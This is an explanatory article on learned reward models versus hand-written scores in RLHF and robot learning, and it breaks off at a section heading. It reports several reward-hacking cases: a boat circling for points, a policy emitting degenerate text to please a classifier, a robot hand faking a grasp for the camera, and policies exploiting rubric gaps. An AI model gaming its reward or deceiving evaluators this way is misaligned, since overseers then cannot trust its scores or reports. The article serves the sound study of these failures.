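# Learned reward models and hand-designed scores for refining language models

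## Written scores, learned scores and two kinds of refinement

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large collection, then adjust it to make its answers useful to the people who ask it questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main ways to do this. People choose between outputs of the model, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write text that the second network rates highly.

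That second network, the reward model, is a learned score. Developers can also design a score by hand, such as a test that code must pass, a count of the words an answer shares with a reference answer, or a list of points that a good reply contains. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF arose for problems whose goal is hard to specify. For example, most people can pick the better of two jokes, though few can define a good one. When somebody can write the goal down, collecting comparisons may only add cost and noise. Much of what people want from a language model falls between these cases, and developers now use both kinds of score, often on the same model. They train on human preferences mainly for style and qualities that are hard to quantify, and on automatic checks for mathematics and code.

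### Generate, score, change

Both kinds of refinement repeat the same steps. A model generates one or more outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the method then changes either the output or the model so that the next score should be higher.

In self-refinement, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it, perhaps several times. Self-Refine, published in 2023, is a well-known version. The "score" may be just a paragraph of criticism. Best-of-n sampling is a cruder method in which the model writes n answers to the same prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so the next request starts from the same model.

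RLHF changes the model's weights. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe a cycle that later work has largely kept. They sample outputs, ask people which of two is better, fit a reward model to the answers, and train the policy (the model that produces the outputs) to score well on that reward model. They can then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and repeat the cycle.

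Some methods refine a model's outputs and then use them to refine the model itself. Rejection sampling picks the highest-scoring answers, as best-of-n does, and the developers then train the model to imitate them. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model revises its answers to fit a list of written principles, and the developers train it on the revisions. Refining outputs takes computing time at every request, while refining the model moves most of that computation into training. However, a fault in the score then affects every answer the model gives after training.

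People take part at different points:

| Method | What changes | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | The text of one answer | Instructions for criticising and rewriting; sometimes a verdict on the result |
| Best-of-n | Which sample the user receives | A written score, or the comparisons behind a reward model |
| Rejection sampling | The weights, through imitation of the best samples | The same as for best-of-n |
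| RLHF | The weights, through reinforcement learning | Comparisons, and the instructions that the labellers follow |

The instructions in the last row are also written criteria, though addressed to people, so they matter more than they may seem to. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalise copying. After training on 60,000 human judgements, their models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

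### Hand-designed scores: programs, formulas and rubrics

The strictest hand-designed score is a program that runs code against tests or checks whether the last line of a solution equals the known answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common form with two terms, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Such rules give the same result every time and have no learned parameters, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that they can score only those aspects of an answer that are unambiguously true or false. This limits them even in mathematics, where a correct result can be written in many equivalent ways and a proof has no final answer to compare with a known one.

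For translation and summarisation, where many outputs are acceptable, researchers have long used formulas that compare the output with a reference answer. BLEU, for translation, and ROUGE, for summaries, count the words and short phrases the two texts share. Both need a reference for every prompt, and a good summary scores badly if its wording differs from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues turned to human judgements for tasks where "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies" for the real goal, and Stiennon and colleagues later compared ROUGE with a reward model.

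Written criteria can be used for even more tasks. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, often with a weight on each item, and a language model is prompted to mark the output against it. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules include exactly five artefacts and a different culture and period for each, and its looser principles include clear organisation and language that stimulates curiosity. Developers usually want a separate rubric for every training prompt, so they have a language model draft the rubrics too. One prompt for drafting science rubrics specifies 7 to 20 items, with weights of 1 to 5 for things the answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common mistakes.

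People write a rubric's text by hand, but the judge that scores against it is a trained model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that researchers began to use language models in place of human labellers after human feedback had made those models more capable and better aligned. The more loosely a rubric item is worded, the more its score depends on what the judge learned in training. For example, a score for how engaging the prose is depends on training that quite possibly included other people's comparisons.

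At the far end, a judge has no rubric. For the chat benchmark MT-Bench, researchers gave the judge a question and two answers and asked which was better, with a general request to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth and to ignore order and length. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a plain LLM judge, which typically applies implicit criteria, from a rubric that states them. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more and one from a strong model costs under a cent. He also describes human data as noisy with little bias and AI judgements as biased with little noise, so averaging over more AI judgements will not remove their errors. One known bias is that models favour their own answers.

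A learned score can also depend on written rules. Jiang and colleagues describe datasets whose makers produced comparisons by rule, for example by assuming that the forum answer with more upvotes is better, or that a larger model writes better answers than a smaller one. A reward model fitted to such data learns the rule and whatever correlates with it.

### How comparisons become a reward model

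To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that produces a single number. The network reads a prompt and an output and returns that number, r. Training rests on an assumption about choice that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their two scores. The function that turns the difference into a probability is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). For each comparison the training program computes

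loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

and adjusts the weights to make it smaller.

Suppose the reward model scores one summary 1 point above another. Since σ(1) = 0.73, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose the first. If the person does, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses the other summary, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. The gradient used to update the weights is also scaled by the prediction error, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so comparisons that the model already predicts well hardly change the weights.

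This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

Ziegler and colleagues first asked people for marks out of ten, which would seem to give more information per question than a comparison. They switched to asking which of four outputs was best because two careful labellers would use the scale differently, and marks drifted as the policy's outputs changed during training. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. Labellers still often disagreed about which output was best. Pairs of labellers made the same choice 38% of the time when judging positive sentiment and 46% when judging summaries, compared with the 25%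 expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another a little over 60% of the time.

Despite that noise, small amounts of data were enough to get good results on simple tasks. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue stories in a positive tone, using a score learned from 5,000 human comparisons of continuations. Labellers preferred its continuations in 77% of cases to those of a model trained on another learned score, a ready-made classifier that recognises positive product reviews.

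### A formula with weights from people

Written and learned scores can be very similar. In an invented example, an editor wants short summaries of an article that makes five main points. Summary A covers four points in 50 words, and summary B covers three in 30. The editor's formula gives one mark for each point covered and subtracts one for every ten words, so A gets 4 − 5 = −1 and B gets 3 − 3 = 0. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, B's one-mark lead corresponds to a prediction that 73% of readers will prefer B.

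The editor then asks some readers. Five compare A with B, and four of them choose A. Five others compare two summaries that cover the same points, one of them ten words longer, and three choose the shorter. The editor keeps the formula but lets the comparison loss set its weights. With two weights and two kinds of pair, the best fit reproduces the readers' choices exactly:

- The second pair isolates length. Two readers in five chose the longer text, so ten extra words are worth log(2/3) = −0.41.
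- Summary A has one more point than B and twenty more words. Four readers in five chose it, which needs a gap of log 4 = 1.39. A point must therefore be worth 1.39 + 0.81 = 2.20.

A now scores 6.76 and B scores 5.38. The average loss over the ten comparisons falls from 0.91 with the editor's weights to 0.59 with the fitted ones. Assigning each option a 50% probability gives a loss of 0.69, so the editor's weights predicted these readers' preferences worse than chance.

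The refitted formula is already a very simple reward model: it scores an output using weights fitted to people's comparisons. Some recent systems do much the same with rubrics. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to write a weighted rubric for each conversation. A judge scores a preferred and a rejected reply on every criterion, and the network's reward increases the more the weighted scores favour the preferred reply. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), rubric methods often depend on extra supervision, either reference answers or preference data.

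The editor's formula cannot learn a new feature. A third summary that covers four points in 40 words, but attributes the main finding to the wrong scientist, scores 7.17 and beats both A and B. Another thousand comparisons would change the two weights, but the score would still not reflect the error, because the formula's only inputs are points and length. A neural reward model takes the text itself as input. If readers keep rejecting summaries with wrong names, the model can learn to score them lower, although nobody listed accuracy as a criterion. It can also learn features that nobody wanted, such as a preference for copied sentences, and nobody can identify them by reading a list of weights.

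### Training against a score

Once developers have a score, they can train the policy to raise it. They do not usually let the policy chase the score alone. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise for a prompt x and an output y is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the output's probability under the policy, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. If training has made an output ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.30, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. For an output made a thousand times as likely, the penalty is 0.69. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which gives the KL penalty its name.

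The penalty mainly serves to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues left it out when they trained a policy to continue stories so that the review classifier would rate them as positive. The policy began to write lines such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier had never learned to mark down.

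In theory, multiplying each output's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the best policy for this objective. The result depends heavily on β. If one output scores 1 point above another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

A coding error in the same project showed the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty. It reversed the sign of both, but in a way that still kept the policy close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write only that while the researchers slept. The text was still fluent because the KL penalty keeps the language natural whatever content the reward favours.

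Three training methods recur in the literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes outputs more likely when they score higher than another network predicted, and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops that network and compares each output's score with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. Both can use any numerical reward, whether it comes from a reward model, a rubric or a test program. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model, by replacing r in the comparison loss with β times the log-probability ratio. Lambert reports that DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but that developers still use it widely because it is simple.

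### When the score rises and quality falls

Every score is a proxy for quality, and reward hacking means raising the score without raising that quality, or while lowering it. The editor's formula is vulnerable to this. A bare ten-word list of five keywords earns 4 marks under the original weights and 10.6 under the fitted ones, more than any real summary above. Rubrics have the same weakness. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that policies can exploit missing criteria or a judge's mistakes, so higher marks don't necessarily mean better answers.

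Over-optimisation is the stage of training or selection at which the score still rises but true quality falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy scores higher on new prompts too, but as Lambert explains, the metric was imperfect from the start.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they fitted smaller reward models to the labels. They then optimised against the small models, by best-of-n and by PPO, and watched the gold score. It rose and later fell, while the small models' scores went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the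 starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d (a − b d)
reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n the peak lies at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models, and more comparisons, pushed the decline back. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models predicted choices hardly better than chance.

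Best-of-n does not change the weights, but it shifts the distribution of outputs users see by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 for four samples, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. Each tenfold increase in compute adds only about 2.3, whereas reinforcement learning can shift the distribution much further. However, the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable gain.

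Their results also qualify the case for the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner, much like ending training early, but at any given distance from the start the gold score was no better than without a penalty. They warned that this finding might depend on their settings. DPO and its relatives have the same problem even though they leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the rise and fall in their quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences.

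How far a policy can safely be optimised against a reward model depends on how much human preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain and checked it with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence allowed or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so raises the ceiling by only about 41%. Training to a larger KL divergence than the data support risks over-optimisation. Like Gao's group, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model in place of people, so their curves don't account for any errors the gold model makes about what people want.

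More comparisons help most when they come from the policy's current outputs, because an old reward model is most likely to be wrong about those. Ziegler and colleagues therefore retrained their reward model throughout training, and found that this mattered for summaries but not for the simpler style tasks. A formula or rubric stays the same unless somebody notices the keyword lists and rewrites it.

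## A simulated backflip: a hand-written reward against human comparisons (2017)

Researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons before they used the method on language models. In those earlier settings, the policy outputs actions, such as the force to apply at each joint. The reward is usually a short program that reads the state of the simulation and returns a number at every time step. It is hard to write one that produces the intended behaviour, and a ready-made score can also mislead.

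In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players try to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course rather than for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with these points as its reward, which researchers assumed would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

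DeepMind (2020) explains this as a side effect of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent intermediate rewards to make the final goal easier to learn. The points for targets changed which behaviour earned the most, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have helped.

### Learning a reward from short clips

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried this the following year. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents with no written reward at all. They used two neural networks, a policy and a reward predictor, and ran three processes at the same time:

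1. The policy acts in the simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total predicted reward.
2. A program picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. A training program refits the reward predictor to the choices collected so far.

The predictor assigns a reward to every time step, and a clip's score is the sum of these rewards. The comparison loss uses the difference between two clips' scores, just as it does for two summaries. No one labels which moment in a clip was good, so the predictor can learn this only over many comparisons, as some movements keep appearing in the clips that people prefer.

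The researchers also allowed for mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten was random. The predicted probability of a choice therefore stays between 5% and 95%, which limits how much a single wrong click can change the predictor. To choose useful questions, they trained several predictors on different samples of the data and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. On some tasks, however, pairs picked at random worked better.

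Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. For an Atari game with 5,000 comparisons, the researchers estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25, so reducing the number of comparisons further would have saved little.

Contractors made most of the comparisons, following written criteria. They judged Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, first by the movement of its centre to the right and then, in a tie, by height.

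### The backflip

No benchmark had a reward for making Hopper do a backflip, so the researchers judged the clips themselves. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the agent could flip, land upright and flip again. In that time it accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task. It was a single line of arithmetic:

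reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

Here backroll is the speed of backward rotation, backslide is the speed of backward travel, and vel_act is the force applied at each joint multiplied by that joint's speed. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. The formula has no term for a clean landing or for how the movement looks.

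The two videos are weak evidence about which backflip is more elegant, because the people who judged them had also built the system and supplied the comparisons. A few more hours of work might also have improved the formula. The difference in effort is clearer. Writing the formula took specialists twice as long as choosing between clips, which requires no knowledge of the simulator's variables.

With the same method, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, where players score by overtaking, an agent learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300 comparisons.

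### Tests on tasks with a known score

To measure how much worse the method performed without a written reward, Christiano and colleagues hid the reward for standard tasks from the agent and used it only to score the results. They used both human labellers and a simulated one, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, though their results varied more. Agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest the learned reward was easier to train on because it rewarded any behaviour that usually came before a high reward.

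People did much better than the simulated labeller on one task, making a four-legged robot called Ant walk. The contractors' instructions put standing upright first. The hand-written reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the contractors' judgement.

The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on simulated comparisons came close to the performance of normally trained agents on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually on Seaquest and Qbert, but never on SpaceInvaders or Breakout. On most games, 5,500 human comparisons worked as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly less well. The researchers attributed the shortfall to mistakes, disagreements between contractors and an uneven pace of work, which left some stretches of play with too many labels and others with too few.

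The two extremes were Qbert and Enduro. In Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because a clip of under two seconds is hard to judge in that game. In Enduro, agents trained on comparisons beat those trained on the real score with the same algorithm. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely earns a point to learn from, but the labellers also favoured clips in which it only got closer to passing one.

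These tests use the game's or simulator's own score as the truth, so they measure how well comparisons can recover a formula that somebody had already written. They also leave out anything labellers cannot see. The researchers removed a penalty for large joint forces from the original robotics rewards because force does not show up on video. OpenAI reports a related problem in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

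### When the comparisons stop early

In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The simulated labeller made the comparisons in this test, so human error cannot explain the failure.

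In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) trace this to situations the agent reached only after the comparisons had stopped. The predictor can overestimate the reward in those situations, which is the same over-optimisation that later appeared in reward models for text.

The Pong agent and the CoastRunners boat both ended up in loops that earned high scores, but the Pong loop is easier to correct. A person comparing a clip of the endless rally with a clip of the agent winning a point will choose the second, whereas correcting the boat requires rewriting the scoring rule.

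The full method therefore collected human comparisons throughout training. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy and the rest from the policy as it developed. For Atari, the predictor used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old behaviour would not outweigh new behaviour.

### Later backflips

Two later studies used Hopper again. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), Gandhi, Oates and colleagues trained one agent on the hand-written backflip reward and another on 350 human comparisons, then counted each agent's flips over eight seconds. The first agent did two flips and the second did one. A third agent, which learned from people's ratings of how closely its movements matched a video of a backflip, also did two.

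The first agent, trained on the formula, did the most flips, which is close to what the formula was written to reward. The agent trained on comparisons had well under half as many comparisons as in 2017, and nobody rated how the flips looked. The third agent also depended partly on the formula, because its video showed the first agent. The formula's scores are a poor guide even to the number of flips. It gave about 19,900 to the first agent and 3,400 to the third.

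In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used 300 human comparisons to teach Hopper to turn over twice in one jump. This required a reward model that also considers the movements leading up to each moment. The 2017 predictor rated each moment separately, but a robot upside down in mid-air can be in the same position at the same speed in its first turn or its second. An agent trained with a moment-by-moment reward failed to learn the double flip. The 2017 formula has the same limitation because it can't count turns.

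Kim and colleagues also compared people's choices with those of a simulated labeller and found that the two often disagreed. In a maze, for example, people considered which way the robot was heading, while the simulated labeller did not. Older kinds of reward model did better on some tasks with simulated labels than with human ones. These differences are a reason to give more weight to the 2017 results with real people, although each of those came from a single training run.

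### Reward functions written by language models

Writing a reward function is a programming task, so researchers have tried giving it to language models. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Their system automates the trial and error. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each and picks the function whose policy performs best. GPT-4 then refines its own work by writing 16 new versions of that function, using a summary of how the value of each term changed during training.

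Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 tasks. The search took a lot of computation, with up to 400 reward functions per task across five separate runs of five rounds each. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes the same drawback, since every request to the language model leads to thousands of training updates.

Eureka also needed a measure of success to pick the best policy, and it used the one that came with each benchmark. A backflip has no such measure, and even where one exists, it can miss what people want. In one test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The new runner was a little slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the one Eureka had produced alone.

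Several later systems replace the measure with human choices. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Text2Reward, which revises its reward code from human feedback. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) had people pick the best and worst of six videos in each of five rounds, and gave the language model the reward code behind both. They count this as 49 comparisons. On all but the simplest tasks, the resulting rewards did better than reward models fitted to as many as 15,000 comparisons. Those comparisons came from a simulated labeller, and the language model had the advantage of access to the task description and the simulator's code. Even so, the result suggests that much of the human effort in the 2017 method went into giving the predictor information that a language model already has.

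Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, built a system that writes reward functions and needs neither human feedback nor a measure of success. They found that the average reward function it wrote failed, so finding a good one took several runs.

The racing game Gran Turismo 7 is a more demanding test because Sony already had a superhuman agent for it, GT Sophy, trained on a reward that experts had refined over time. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a one-sentence instruction to win races, obey the rules and be a good sport. In each of four rounds, the system trained agents on five reward functions, and a video-capable model chose the best by comparing them in pairs. A researcher then wrote comments on the winner for the next round.

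All ten runs produced agents that stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track, and three of those agents finished higher on average than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three runs stayed within the limits and one beat GT Sophy. Choosing the winner was apparently easier to automate than writing the comments, since the video model agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% rate at which the experts agreed with one another.

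A system from October 2026 also automates the comments. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure much like the boat's, in which a four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones, yet still earn a high reward for moving forward. In ROOT, a video model describes what is wrong with each trained robot's movement. Language models then revise the reward code, using a record of all earlier attempts. On three tasks with an unusual gait, robots trained with the full system moved their legs in the right pattern 51% of the time on average. This fell to 11% without the record, and to 2% without either the record or the video model's comments.

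People who compared ROOT's robots with those of five earlier methods, including Eureka, preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of cases, depending on the gait. That lead is modest, and negligible at the low end. On two gaits, people preferred ROOT even though other methods scored higher on the formula for correct footfalls, so the formula still didn't capture everything they liked.

Automated revision therefore now matches experts on many tasks where success is easy to measure, but it is less reliable when the goal is how a movement should look. The video models also misjudge movements. In *ROOT*'s final tests, a panel of them gave one rival method's trotting robot 3.94 out of 5, although its score for a correct trot was zero. None of the five methods that Sadikoglu and colleagues compared was a reward model trained on people's choices, so their results don't show whether one would do better. Researchers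 are still building reward models for robots from comparisons, and *Robometer* (2026) aims to make them work across many tasks.

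## Summaries: word overlap against a learned reward model (2020)

Researchers began using ROUGE, a standard formula for scoring summaries, in 2004, long before they had reward models. It measures word overlap with a reference summary. Because this formula already existed, summarising allows a more direct test than the backflip, whose formula took two hours to write.

### How ROUGE can rank a false summary above a true one

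If a summary has m words, the reference has n, and they have k words in common, then

ROUGE-1 = 2k / (m + n)

A summary scores lower if it leaves out words from the reference or adds words that aren't in it. ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring words. For ROUGE-L, k is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan to close the library."

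| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council approved the plan to close the library." (false) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| "Councillors voted to keep the library open." (true) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The first summary gets the decision backwards but shares eight of its nine words with the reference. The second is correct but shares only "to", "the" and "library". A second reference with different wording would help, but most large summarisation datasets have only one reference per document, as Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*.

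The references can also be poor. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary in a widely used dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The researchers read the 20 cases, out of 143, where the ratings most strongly favoured the opening sentences. The reference left out a key point in 13 cases and contained information not in the article in 10. The news sites had probably written the references as highlights for people who had already seen the headline. A model that imitates such a reference, including its faults, gets a high ROUGE score.

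ROUGE works better as an average over many documents, because accidents of wording tend to cancel out. Böhm and colleagues describe it as a reliable way to rank whole summarisation systems, but training requires a score for each summary. When Böhm and colleagues compared ROUGE with people's ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.29. About 60% of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good according to the ratings.

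### Training on ROUGE

Researchers at the software company Salesforce tried ROUGE as a reward three years before the OpenAI study. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to imitate reference summaries of news articles word by word. They then trained it further with ROUGE-L as the reward, either alone or combined with imitation. Five people rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for how well it read and how well it captured the important parts:

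| Training | ROUGE-1 (×100) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE and imitation | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE score but the worst summaries, many of which ended in fragments. One summary of a motor racing report ended with "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It also seemed to credit the driver Jenson Button with finishing ahead of a rival in a race that Button never started. The summary still had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with 42 for the imitation model's summary of the same report.

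Readers rated summaries from the combined training highest, so ROUGE was of some use as a reward. Imitation kept the policy close to sentences that people write, a role much like that of the KL penalty in RLHF. But the gain over imitation alone was only about 0.3 points on each scale, and Paulus and colleagues give no margin of error.

Böhm and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a learned score. They turned the 2,500 rated summaries into pairs and fitted a small neural network with the comparison loss. The network reads the article and the summary, so it needs no reference summary. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the ratings of summaries it had not been trained on. They also tried a partly hand-designed score, in which only the numerical representation of the sentences was learned. A fixed formula adds points for similarity between the summary's sentences and the article's and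 subtracts points for repetition. The best version of this score had a correlation of 0.40, higher than ROUGE's but lower than the network's.

They then trained the same summariser with each reward. The version trained on ROUGE scored higher on ROUGE-1, 40.9 against 39.2. Readers rated the version trained on the learned reward higher for 15 of 20 articles, and the ROUGE version higher for three. There were only three readers, but the difference in average rating was statistically significant.

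The researchers still used some hand-designed rules alongside the learned score. They made this summariser stop once its text was 1.2 times as long as the reference. For another system, which copies sentences from the article, they added a fixed bonus for each of the first three sentences it chose.

### A shortcut learned from the labellers

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model that produced summaries by copying from the source text. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the model's summary for 55% of the Reddit posts and 60% of the news articles.

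Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by imitation. The imitation model did worse because it paraphrased and often swapped names. The shortcut that labellers were suspected of using would therefore usually have led them to judge accuracy correctly. But the researchers had wanted summaries in new words, and the labels didn't reflect that.

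A larger reward model would not have fixed this, because the choices favored copying. ROUGE did not guard against copying either, since the first three sentences of news articles had a higher average ROUGE score than the imitation model's summaries.

Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed how they gathered data. They collected labels continuously while the policy trained, so by the time they identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model. They planned to collect labels in batches next time. They also warned against judging a model with the same labellers who trained it, because a high rating may only mean that the policy has learned those labellers' habits.

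### 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries

The same group at OpenAI did so in the 2020 study. Stiennon and colleagues used posts from the discussion site Reddit whose writers had added their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. They trained on these posts rather than on news because copying the opening sentences of a Reddit post makes a poor summary. They kept only posts with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on people's choices.

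The researchers took much more care over the labels. According to OpenAI, about 80 contractors did the work and were paid by the hour, not by the number of summaries they judged. During training, labellers were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they understood each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from whether the summary captures the essence of the post to style, but gave no fixed rule for weighing them against each other.

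On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The reward model was therefore learning something close to the researchers' idea of a good summary, which had not been true in 2019.

The method repeats the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training the policy, here with PPO and a KL penalty. Labellers compared summaries from the current policy, the model it started from and other sources, including summaries written by the posts' authors. The researchers fitted each new reward model to all the choices collected so far. In the final runs, the policy wrote a million summaries during PPO training.

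The researchers applied this to models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and collected 64,832 comparisons. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with those by the posts' authors. They preferred the smaller feedback model's summaries 61% of the time and the larger one's about 70% of the time. For a model ten times as large as the smaller one, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, they preferred the model's summaries 43% of the time. Labellers gave the larger feedback model's summaries full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the authors' own, and the improvement was greatest in coverage of important information.

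These figures compare RLHF with imitation, so by themselves they do not show that a reward model is a better score than ROUGE. Imitation has its own weaknesses, since it teaches a model to reproduce bad summaries along with good ones and does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Two other experiments in the study give stronger evidence about which score is better.

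### Which score predicts people's choices?

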